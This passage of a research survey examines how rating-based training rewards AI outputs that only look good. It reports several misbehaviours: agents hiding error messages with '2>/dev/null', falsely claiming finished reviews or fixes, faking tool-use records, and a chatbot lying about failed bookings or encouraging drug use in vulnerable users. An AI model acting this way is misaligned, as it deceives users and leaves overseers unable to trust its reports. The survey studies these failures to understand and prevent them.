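Emissions are easier to price. An illustrative price of $100 per tonne would add 3.5 cents to a kilowatt-hour that might cost the provider 10 cents. Electricity is only part of the cost of running a chatbot, so a provider that already watches its spending on tokens would have only slightly more reason to shorten its answers.

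## Websites judged by how they look in the browser

When an AI model builds a website, the site's hidden flaws often harm people other than the one who asked for it. A blind visitor may be unable to fill in a form, or an attacker may copy the customers' records. The person who asked for the site can try it in a browser without noticing either problem. Many people now make software by describing what they want and accepting the result if it seems to work, which programmers call vibe coding.

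### What a WebDev Arena voter can check

Arena, which ranks AI models by public vote, launched WebDev Arena in December 2024. A user types a request such as "Build a simple chess game", and two models each write a web app. The user tries both apps and votes for the better one, calls a tie or rejects both. A Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a ranking. Arena uses the votes to compare models, not to train them. However, about 10,500 of the comparisons are public, along with the code, and developers could fit a reward model to them.

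Voters can learn much more from a running app than from a short clip, because they can press every button and play a chess game to the end. They rejected both apps in 18% of votes, often because the code didn't compile or relied on a missing library.

However, ordinary clicking doesn't show how an app handles malicious input or what a screen reader would read aloud. Each app runs in its own isolated virtual machine, so a security hole harms nobody during the test. A voter who opened the code could look for such problems, but few people would read hundreds of lines before casting one vote. Arena's standing instructions to the models ask for an interactive app with consistent colours and good spacing, but don't mention security or accessibility.

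Votes are noisy even on what the browser shows. In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had two experts judge 100 of the comparisons again with the apps running. The experts matched the original vote only 53% of the time and each other 65% of the time. Without ties, these figures rose to 77% and 91%, so much of the disagreement was about when to call a tie. With a checklist for each request, covering what the user had asked for, how the page looked and how it behaved, the experts agreed with each other about 90% of the time. The checklists gave them no new information about problems that a browser doesn't show.

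### Screenshots as a training reward

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReLook*, trained two small language models to write web pages, using an AI judge's opinion of the rendered page as the reward. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL 72B, receives the user's request, the code and three screenshots. The program takes one screenshot when the page has loaded, one a second later and one a second after that. They can show an animation running, but not what happens when a visitor presses a button. The reward is

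reward = visual score × length factor

The visual score runs from 0 to 1 and drops to 0 if any screenshot is invalid, for example because the page failed to render. The length factor is 1 for outputs of up to 12,000 tokens and falls to 0 at 14,000.

The share of pages that rendered properly rose from about 40% to about 80% during training. A different AI judge scored the results on a scale of 0 to 100. For the model based on Qwen2.5 7B, the average score rose from 21.6 to 24.9 with the visual reward alone, and to 25.8 with the rule about invalid screenshots. It reached 27.9 when the model also revised its pages during training and kept only revisions that scored higher. Five people then compared pages from the trained and original models on 100 tasks. By majority vote, the trained model won 50, lost 20 and tied 30.

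The judge scores a page on how well it follows the request, its layout, its typography and colours, and whether its interactive parts work. It also has the code, so it could notice a security hole or a form without labels, but nothing in the criteria directs it to look for such problems.

AI judges use code when they have it. In *WebDevJudge*, GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts' preferences 70.3% of the time when it had both code and screenshots, 69.6% with code alone and 60.6% with screenshots alone. A human expert agreed 84.6% of the time. But reading code is an unreliable way to find out what it does. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 read the code of web pages to decide whether particular features worked, and 28% of the features it judged to be working were not. A judge that makes this mistake about a feature is likely to miss subtle security holes too.

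### Pale text and missing labels

Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, measured accessibility defects, which raters can miss when they judge a site by how it looks. They had coding agents running recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 build 90 websites, split equally among course catalogues, meal planners and travel journals with charts. The requests didn't mention accessibility. A program worked through each site's pages and forms, and three automatic checkers looked for violations of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the usual international standard.

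Of the 90 sites, 80 passed every functional test, but none was free of accessibility violations. All 90 broke the rule on minimum colour contrast, with an average of 63 offending elements per site. The standard defines contrast as

contrast = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

where L₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Text of ordinary size needs a contrast of at least 4.5. Grey text with a luminance of 0.25 on a white page has a contrast of 1.05 / 0.30 = 3.5, so it fails, although most people with good eyesight could read it.

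Raters can see poor contrast, unlike motor heat, but those with good eyesight don't experience its effect on someone with poor eyesight. They may even prefer pale grey text because it looks restrained, in which case training on their votes would make contrast worse.

Labels missing from the code, by contrast, are invisible on screen. A sighted user of a meal planner sees the word "Servings" beside a box and knows what to type. A screen reader can reliably connect the two only if the code links them, and otherwise it may announce just an empty text box. Huq and colleagues found form controls without reliable labels in 27 of the 30 meal planners. A planner with proper labels can look and behave exactly like one without them, so voters using a mouse and screen would have no reason to prefer either.

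Other defects appear only when someone uses the site with a keyboard or screen reader. In 18 of the 30 course catalogues, keyboard users couldn't reach some scrolling areas. Charts in 25 of the 30 travel journals had faults such as missing names, so a screen reader couldn't describe them properly.

Three blind testers confirmed that the defects caused difficulty. They reported 10, 7 and 5 problems on a meal planner but only 2, 2 and 3 on a travel journal, although the checkers had flagged 25 elements on the journal and 15 on the planner. A count of violations is therefore a poor guide to how hard a site is to use, partly because the checkers count low contrast, which doesn't affect someone who can't see the page.

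### Working code that attackers can exploit

Security holes are even harder to notice, because a site can work perfectly until somebody attacks it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, took 186 features from open-source Python projects in which a human programmer had once introduced a vulnerability. They removed each feature's code, asked an agent to rewrite it from a description of what it should do, and ran separate tests for function and security.

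The agent that produced the most working code used Claude 4 Sonnet. It solved 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% both correctly and securely, so about 21% of its working solutions were secure.

One of its solutions checks passwords for Django, a widely used framework for building websites. If an account has no usable password, the code answers immediately, whereas a secure version would take as long as a normal check. An attacker can time the replies to find out which usernames exist. Someone testing the login page would see only that it accepts the right password and rejects the wrong one.

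Newer models write working code more often. The *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, by Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), gave six agents 450 tasks, built from 150 real vulnerabilities, in seven programming languages. The specifications never mention security. The security tests attack the running program, for example by giving a document importer an archive that tries to write files outside its own folder. Depending on the agent, 73.6% to 91.3% of solutions worked, but only 16.4% to 25.1% both worked and were secure. These ranges put the secure share of each agent's working solutions between about 18% and 34%.

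These percentages don't apply to software in general, because both benchmarks consist of features that programmers are known to have written insecurely, and Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured difficult cases. Many of the tasks also have no web page to look at. The percentages still show that passing a functional test is weak evidence that code of this kind is secure, and a functional test is usually the most that a person at a browser can perform.

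### Whether training on appearance is to blame

None of these measurements shows that preference training caused the defects. The models learned from public code, much of it written by people who made the same mistakes. Every task in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark began with such a mistake. Developers also reward coding models for passing functional tests, and that reward leaves out security even though no rater is involved.

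The requests may also be a cause, since they asked only for a working product, but better requests improve security only a little. Zhao and colleagues already included a general security reminder in their prompts. When they also told the agent which type of weakness to avoid, the share of correct and secure solutions rose from 11.8% to 15.1%. When the agent had to identify the likely weaknesses itself, that share was 14.5%, and the share of working solutions fell from 57% to 50%.

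To isolate the effect of training on appearance, researchers would have to train copies of one model with different rewards and compare their defects. Tsai, Mao and colleagues (2026) come closest in *WebUIProof*. They first trained Qwen 2.5 14B to imitate examples of web code. They then trained one copy of that model on an AI judge's scores for screenshots and another on a mixed reward that also included interaction tests and measures of the code. A separate AI agent tested the finished pages by clicking and typing. Pages earned full credit for each test they passed and half credit for partial success.

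| Training | Pages that failed to build | Test score, all pages | Test score, pages that built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 56% | 26% | 60% |
| Screenshot reward | 41% | 39% | 66% |
| Mixed reward | 36% | 42% | 65% |

Training on screenshots made the pages work better. Much of the gain came from fewer build failures, which are obvious in a screenshot. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows that the pages that did build also improved, and that the mixed reward's advantage over the screenshot reward came entirely from fewer build failures.

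When Tsai and colleagues shifted reward weight from the screenshot score to the interaction tests, the share of pages that passed all their tests rose from about 28% to 37%, while the visual scores fell. Rewarding appearance was better than no further training, but beyond some point, giving it more weight made the pages function less well.

When *ReLook* used the visual reward alone, the share of functional tests passed on one benchmark fell from 65.0% to 63.3% for the Qwen model but rose from 57.5% to 61.8% for the model based on Llama 3.1 8B.

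Both studies measured function, and functional failures are visible, such as a blank page after a crash or a gap where a button is missing. An unlabelled form or an exploitable login page shows no such sign, so training on appearance could affect these defects quite differently. Running the accessibility checkers and simulated attacks on a model's pages before and after it was trained on screenshots would test this. Neither team did so, and the effect on accessibility and security remains unknown.

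### What running the code adds

The rendered page can mislead raters, but it also shows them a lot that they would miss by reading only the code. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two photo-gallery sites whose code looks equally reasonable. When both programs run, one produces an attractive grid of pictures and the other clearly falls short.

On Zhuo and colleagues' website, people run, test and edit programs written by two anonymous models, and then vote. The researchers used about 4,700 conversations from the site to test 15 AI judges. Each judge predicted which program the voter had preferred, or whether the voter had called it a tie. It did this once from the code alone and once with the results of running it, such as screenshots, plots and error logs.

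Thirteen of the 15 judges predicted the votes better when given the results. The most accurate, Qwen2.5-VL 72B, improved from 58.7% to 66.2%. The gains were largest for tasks such as drawing diagrams, where Claude Sonnet 4 went from 55.0% to 71.8%. The other two judges, both from the InternVL3 family, became less accurate, and the larger of them fell from 57.3% to 46.8%.

The voters had run the programs themselves, so it makes sense that a judge predicts their votes better after seeing similar evidence. Agreement with voters doesn't measure whether a judge catches defects that the voters missed. If a judge noticed a security hole and chose the safer program, this would count as an error on the benchmark whenever the voter had preferred the other one. The results are good evidence that judges should see the running program, but they don't show that seeing it is enough.

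Like the French chatbot site, Zhuo and colleagues' site shows both results at the same time so that a faster model doesn't gain votes for its speed.

### Instructions, tests and rewards that cover hidden defects

The easiest fix is to give the agent better instructions without changing the model. Huq and colleagues rebuilt 24 of their sites twice, once giving the agent a general accessibility guide and once giving it a guide to colour contrast that included scripts for measuring contrast.

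The general guide raised the average accessibility score from 88.1 to 92.1 out of 100, but the functional score fell from 97.4 to 78.4. Some repairs caused new problems. Agents gave buttons more descriptive hidden names that no longer matched the words on the screen. These names can help someone who uses a screen reader, but a person who controls the computer by voice may say the visible words and get no response.

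With the contrast guide, the share of elements with poor contrast fell from 12.5% to 4.0%, about as low as with the general guide (4.6%). The functional score fell only slightly, to 94.3, and on the meal planners it rose by about 2 points. The agents used the scripts heavily, measuring contrast instead of judging it by eye. Still, none of the 48 rebuilt sites was fully accessible.

Tsai and colleagues changed the training reward instead. Their mixed reward is

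reward = 0.6 × screenshot score + 0.3 × interaction score + 0.1 × code score

with some further bonuses and penalties. To calculate the interaction score, a program lists the buttons, links and input boxes on the page, and an AI model suggests what to do with them. The program carries out these actions and records how many have the expected kind of effect. The code score gives small bonuses for features such as code that responds to user actions.

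The interaction tests make up for a weakness in the screenshot score, which rewards buttons, tables and charts just because they are visible. The screenshot score also gives zero to any page that displays an error message, so a page can score better by hiding one. But the tests can't replace the screenshot score, because models trained on the tests alone tended to write plain, minimal pages. The tests also don't cover accessibility or security. For example, a program that finds a box by its position in the code can fill it in even if the box has no label.

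Security needs its own tests. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibe*, compared two agents on tasks that both had solved correctly. The agent that wrote less secure code was less than half as likely to plan for security risks or test for them, and it tended to stop once the functional tests passed.

Training on examples of secure code alone had mostly improved how well the code worked, without reliably making it more secure. The researchers therefore trained the model, Qwen 3.5 35B, on examples of ordinary coding, coding with a hint about the relevant weakness, predicting security risks from a description, and writing security tests.

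One version then went through reinforcement learning with these rewards:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No code change submitted | −1 |
| Change cannot be applied | −0.75 |
| Fails both functional and security tests | −0.5 |
| Passes functional tests only | 0.5 |
| Passes both | 1 |

Making a working solution secure adds half a point to the reward, while breaking it completely subtracts a whole point. This discourages security measures that break too many working solutions. When Zhao and colleagues asked their agent to work out the likely weaknesses, it produced 7 fewer working solutions per 100 tasks and 2.7 more secure ones. If every failed solution scored −0.5, the total reward would fall by 7 − 1.35 = 5.65 points per 100 tasks. A developer who cared more about security would have to give a larger bonus for it.

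A second version of the model learned during training to choose the same words as a copy that had received a description of the vulnerability. The second version did not see the description.

On average across two benchmarks that Wang and colleagues had kept out of training, the version trained on test results solved 10.9 percentage points more tasks than the original model. The version trained with hints solved 4.8 points more tasks both correctly and securely, but lost some function compared with the model before this last stage. The training also raised the share of correct and secure solutions on Zhao and colleagues' benchmark by up to 11.5 points for types of weakness that hadn't appeared in training. Learning to write more secure code didn't make the model worse at ordinary programming tasks, where performance improved by up to 4.1 points.

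This approach requires security tests. Wang and colleagues used 760 tasks that came with them, but requests typed into WebDev Arena have none, so someone would have to write suitable attacks before the same reward could be used there.

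## A software agent that hides an error message

A person who asks an agent to install software rarely watches every command. They read the log afterwards, and the agent's commands affect what the log contains. Lang and colleagues built a small mathematical example in which training on a rater's votes teaches an agent to suppress error messages. The rater here cares about everything that matters but has to judge it from an incomplete log, whereas in the recommender model the designer left some of what people want out of the objective.

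The agent installs the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card, which earns 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general calculations on the card. A successful CUDA installation earns 10 points and a failed one loses 5. The agent can also add `2>/dev/null` to the command, which discards error messages but keeps the message that confirms success. If the installation then fails, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers. For the person, a hidden failure is r points worse than a visible one.

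### How suspicious the rater has to be

The rater's belief is a probability for each course of events that could have produced the log. The return (V in the earlier notation) is the total reward of what actually happened. The return as it looks to the rater (S) is the average return over those possible courses of events, weighted by their probabilities.

The important log is the silent one, which confirms the drivers and doesn't mention CUDA. Let h be the probability that the rater gives to a hidden failure. If the agent simply stopped, the return is 1. If it hid a failure, the return is 1 − 5 − r, or −4 − r. To the rater, the silent log is therefore worth

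(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h × (5 + r)

A failure that shows in the log is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding pays as long as silence looks better than that:

1 − h × (5 + r) > −4, which means h < 5 / (5 + r)

If r is 1, the threshold is 5/6, so the agent learns to hide errors unless the rater is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. If r is 5, the threshold falls to 50%. The chance of a successful installation doesn't affect the threshold, because a success looks the same with either command. Lang and colleagues also trained simulated agents with many combinations of r and h, and the agents' behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts.

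The table uses r = 1, a 50% chance of success and a rater who thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean either thing.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA with errors suppressed | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training favours the third option, although it is half a point worse than the second. All of that loss comes from the person's dislike of hidden failures.

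A more suspicious rater would solve the problem here, but not when CUDA is unlikely to install. If the chance of success is below one third, the best choice is to stop after installing the drivers. If the chance is 10% and the rater is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure, stopping looks worth −4.4 points to the rater, while a hidden attempt looks worth −2.9 on average and an open attempt −2.5. The agent therefore learns to make the open attempt, which is actually worth 3.5 points less than stopping. A more trusting rater would teach it to make a hidden attempt, which is worse still. No level of suspicion teaches it to stop, because a hidden attempt produces either the same silent log as stopping or a visible success, which scores higher.

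### A log that nobody wanted to read

In a second example, the agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Installing NumPy earns 5 points, and a failed attempt loses 1. By default the log shows only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as stopping after Python. The agent can add a `--verbose` flag to make the success visible, but this also fills the log with text the person doesn't want, which loses r points.

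Let p be the chance of success and t the rater's trust, meaning the probability they give to a quiet success when the log is silent. Counting from the moment Python is installed, stopping looks like 5t points. A verbose attempt is worth

p × (5 − r) − (1 − p) = p × (6 − r) − 1

and looks like what it is. The trained agent therefore stops if t is above (p × (6 − r) − 1) / 5, and otherwise installs NumPy verbosely. With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the threshold is 0.3.

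The quiet installation is the best choice, averaging 2 points compared with 1.5 for the verbose installation and 0 for stopping. Training never selects it, because a quiet attempt leaves either the same silent log as stopping or a visible error, so any rater will score it lower on average than stopping. With a trusting rater, the agent learns never to install NumPy, and with a sceptical one, it learns to use the verbose installation, which clutters the log.

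### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error as the amount by which the return looks better to the rater than it is, and the underestimation error as the amount by which it looks worse. Each is zero when the mistake goes the other way, and both are averaged over everything an agent might do.

An agent shows deceptive inflation if raters overestimate it more than a reference agent and it also looks better to them overall. The agent that suppresses CUDA errors fits this definition. Raters overestimate it by 1.5 points on average, whereas they judge the agent with normal logging correctly.

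An agent shows overjustification if raters underestimate it less but it is actually worse, as in the verbose installation. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly hour with an adviser going through last week's work. The adviser learns more about the student's work, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

They state in Theorem 4.5 that these are the only ways this kind of training can go wrong. An agent that looks best to the rater but isn't truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with an agent that is truly best but doesn't look best. They assume that the same events always produce the same log, and that the developer has unlimited comparisons from a rater whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

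The proof follows from one identity:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

The trained agent has a higher apparent value than the best agent but a lower true value. Overestimation minus underestimation must therefore be higher for the trained agent, so raters overestimate it more or underestimate it less. More overestimation with a higher apparent value is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower true value is called overjustification. The same result holds for direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model.

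The theorem doesn't limit how much value is lost, which was half a point in one case above and 3.5 in another. The definitions also fit some cases better than others. The agent that never installs NumPy shows deceptive inflation, as expected, but it also counts as overjustifying, even though it does nothing to justify itself. It meets that definition because raters never underestimate it, while they would sometimes underestimate an agent that installs quietly, and because it is truly worse than the quiet installer.

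### When the rater's beliefs are known exactly

Ordinary RLHF treats raters as if they had seen everything. A developer who knew what raters believe when they see each log could correct for their limited view, and Lang and colleagues examine how much this would help.

Suppose a rater sees a log that confirms a successful CUDA installation and thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent had suppressed errors. One person values CUDA at 10 points either way. Another values it at 50 points if errors were suppressed and at 0 if they weren't. For this second person the log is worth

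0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 0 = 10

so the two would vote identically in every comparison. However, the first would like the agent to log normally, and the second would like it to suppress errors. The second person's wishes are odd, but the votes give no reason to rule them out.

Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for what remains undecided. They prove in Theorem 5.2 that two sets of wishes produce the same votes exactly when the difference between them, apart from a constant, averages to zero under the rater's belief for every possible log. The wishes must also assign points to each state the computer passes through, and this requirement can remove the ambiguity.

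It does so in the NumPy example, where only the silent log has two explanations. The developer can calculate the value of stopping after installing Python from three other logs. It equals the value of installing Python and then visibly failing with NumPy, minus the value of failing with NumPy straight away, plus the value of stopping straight away. With that result, the developer can use the votes on silent logs to work out the value of a quiet success.

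Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four versions of the two examples. They calculated the votes from the formula instead of collecting them from people, and set r to 1 throughout.

| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief about a silent log | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that models the rater's view | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Suppresses errors | Suppresses errors | Logs normally |
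| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Tries openly | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Stops | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Installs verbosely | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

Ordinary RLHF never found the best choice, and the corrected version found it in three of the four cases. Lang and colleagues attribute the corrected version's success in the second row to luck, because the votes on CUDA leave the same ambiguity there as in the first row.

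The correction would be much harder to apply to real raters, because their beliefs differ and nobody assigns a probability to every possible state of a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what raters expect about the few features they care about. They prove that when no ambiguity remains, a small mistake about the rater's beliefs causes only a small mistake in the learned values. They also construct an ambiguous case in which values that fit the votes perfectly lead to a worse agent than ordinary RLHF would.

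### Evaluators with three to ten minutes

The best-known test on trained language models comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to judge a program. They could open the whole passage, or write tests and run the code, so they were limited mainly by time. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters.

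For the questions, the training reward came from one of two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments and the other on general votes on chatbots. For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

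| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after training, but the share of correct outputs hardly changed. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the extra approvals weren't due to a lack of effort. The trained models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, and their wrong programs were harder to read. One of the trained model's programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of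 the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward only for correctness, either the right answer to a question or a program that passed all the tests. Correctness rose, and the share of wrong outputs that fooled evaluators rose much less than in the other runs. This suggests that rewards that imitated hurried judges caused much of the effect. For the questions, though, the correctness reward did not depend on the model's argument. The arguments stayed unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure, so part of the difference arose because nothing had trained the model to persuade.

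Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found serious problems with the question-answering runs. The program had cut the passages to under 500 tokens, which left too little information to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward model never received the passage, so it could not be used to check whether answers were correct, and the model being trained could not learn to answer correctly.

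They repeated the run that used general chatbot votes, this time with a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too. When they kept the new model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. It didn't fall as the reward rose, but it had little room to fall because the model was already guessing between two answers.

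Wen and colleagues defend their set-up in a reply printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They say that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they withheld the passage to imitate people who have no time to check it. But their own evaluators did have the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for.

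The question-answering runs are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. They still fit the theory of Lang and colleagues, because the reward model had very incomplete information and the incentive to mislead disappeared once it was given more. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations. The programming result is more robust. The software cut about 30% of the problem descriptions, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect.

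### Agents that misreport their own work

Agents now finish long tasks with a written report, and many developers read it instead of the log. The theory doesn't cover this case, because Lang and colleagues assume that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the computer, whereas an agent can report success in the same few words whether or not it succeeded. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes agents that oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks.

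In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 recent models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service. They checked the record of each run to see which files the agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, although every collection was short enough for the models to read in full. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent ended by falsely claiming that it had reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unread files.

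Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their users knew the review was incomplete. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday work.

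How often coding agents are found to misreport everyday work depends heavily on what counts as a misreport. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real programming sessions, and found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. These claims range from a wrong count of to-do items to a report of a fix that never reached its destination. In one session the agent passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done". *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* counted only severe overselling and found it in 1.8% of sessions from the same collection.

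Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. Of these, 22.6% involved inaccurate reporting. Such episodes became less common over time, but the share involving inaccurate reporting grew. These figures exclude misreports that developers didn't notice, which matter most for hidden costs.

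The errors also tend to make the work sound better than it was, whereas random mistakes would sometimes make it sound worse. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with the records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, and in all nine the agent had claimed that the work was complete. They contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. One of the nine reports also left out four regressions, or drops in performance, that the agent had recorded in its notes.

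*A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) describes an experiment that closely resembles the silent log. An agent sends a broad query to a tool, the tool accepts it, and the results never come back. The user then asks a question that only those results could answer. None of GPT-5.5's 200 reports flagged the missing data, and telling the model to be honest made no difference, although the same instruction made reports much more open in most of the study's other scenarios. The model may not have noticed that anything was missing.

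Agents can also leave side effects unreported. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 207 cases, including both incidents and demonstrated attacks, in which agents damaged or leaked files. One agent corrupted a settings file while installing a tool and then deleted the file, which wiped out the user's server configurations and access tokens. Among cases where the agent's reaction was known, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened, and 21% recognised the harm and apologised. People are more likely to write up dramatic cases, so the proportions may not be typical.

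An agent can also report a problem honestly but too late. In a test from *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), agents had to act on a record when another record also matched the request. When the action was an irreversible cancellation and Qwen3.5-27B went ahead, it mentioned the other match in 63% of runs, but only after cancelling.

None of these studies compared agents trained with different rewards, so they don't show that misinformed judges caused the behaviour. Smyth and colleagues consider that explanation plausible, since a judge may prefer a report that claims to be complete over one that admits a gap. They cite OpenAI's explanation that o3, a 2025 model, made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released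 after that change, still claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs.

Smyth and colleagues' other explanation does not depend on the judge making a mistake. If training tasks were so easy that agents always did the work they reported, they could not have learned from the reward to distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it. Their reports would differ from their work only later, on tasks long enough to make the work tedious.

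### Raters who learn the agent's habits

The rater in the installation example never changes their mind about what a silent log means, but a rater who knew the agent's habits would judge silent logs more accurately. If an agent always tries CUDA and always suppresses errors, every silent log means a hidden failure. A rater who knows this sets h to 1, values the log at its true −5 points and gives the agent no reason to hide errors. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that if the rater knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly about the consequences, the apparent value equals the true value, even if the rater sees nothing.

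They call this case unrealistic, and raters would struggle to get close to it through experience. Someone who reads only logs never finds out which of the logs that show no error hid a failure, unless they later learn whether the installation worked. Many paid raters see a few outputs from each of several versions of a model, so they have little chance to learn how any one version tends to behave. Wen and colleagues' evaluators didn't know which outputs came from the trained model, so they couldn't become more wary of it.

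Even a rater who did learn might not settle on the right level of suspicion. Once suspicion passed 83%, training would push the agent back to normal logging. The few silent logs that remained would mostly come from attempts where the agent had stopped. A rater who noticed this would become more trusting, until training rewarded hiding errors again.

### Deception without intent

Deceptive inflation means that, on average, raters overestimate the agent more and the agent looks better as a result. The agent doesn't have to intend this. Lang and colleagues borrow a philosophical definition of deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth, though many people would use the word more narrowly. A programmer who adds `2>/dev/null` out of habit, to keep the screen tidy, leaves the same error messages out of the log as one who wants to conceal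 a failure. Smyth and colleagues avoid the question of intent by checking only whether the agent did the work it reported.

The person who relies on the log suffers the same harm whether the agent hides the error by habit or to win approval. But the agent's intent affects what it does when it learns that someone is checking the full record. An agent that acts by habit will probably keep suppressing errors, and the check will catch it. An agent that seeks approval may log honestly while it expects a check, or it may tamper with the record.

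Evidence is mixed on whether current agents mislead in order to score well. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that overselling looks "reflex-like, not reward-pursuit-like", because it continues even when users make clear that they dislike it. But Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, into OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a 2026 test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect the records of their work and tried ways of altering those records. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 records contained clear signs of faked tool use.

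## Giving judges more to see

If judges approve bad behaviour because they see too little, one remedy is to show them more. Researchers have tried showing them what happens after a conversation ends, and giving them readings recorded while a robot moves. A third option is a judge that can get more information from the same video.

### Ratings given too early

A booking chatbot's customer is in much the same position as the person who reads an installation log. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the chatbot tries to book a ticket and the booking tool returns an error. The user can't see the error and tends to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentions a problem.

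The chatbot learned to tell users falsely that their booking had gone through, or to carry on as if it had never tried to make one. Sometimes it tried to discourage them from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A traveller would discover a false confirmation at the airport, if not sooner, but by then the good rating would already have been used in training.

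Williams and colleagues used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot then stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of them instead, which is harder to detect. In another task, where the chatbot acted as a therapist, mixing in standard safety examples helped little, even when they made up 75% of the training data.

The therapist task also shows how an average can hide harm. Only 2% of the simulated users gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit, such as drug use. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving the others appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no worse than before training.

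The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers had written them to reward bad behaviour. The results therefore show the effect of training on such ratings, but not how often real people give them.

### Ratings after a simulated outcome

One way to avoid rewarding a false confirmation is to ask for the rating later. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) do this without making anyone wait. After the conversation, a language model simulates what the customer does next and how it turns out, and the judge gives feedback only after seeing the simulated outcome.

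Their main test is an online shop with three products to choose from. The chatbot has a list of each product's features, which the customer can't see. The customer needs one particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and would like to pay as little as possible for it. The real benefit of the visit is

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the feature
- the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, if the product has the feature.

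A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and compared the service in two shops. The table gives results for chatbots based on Llama 2 7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
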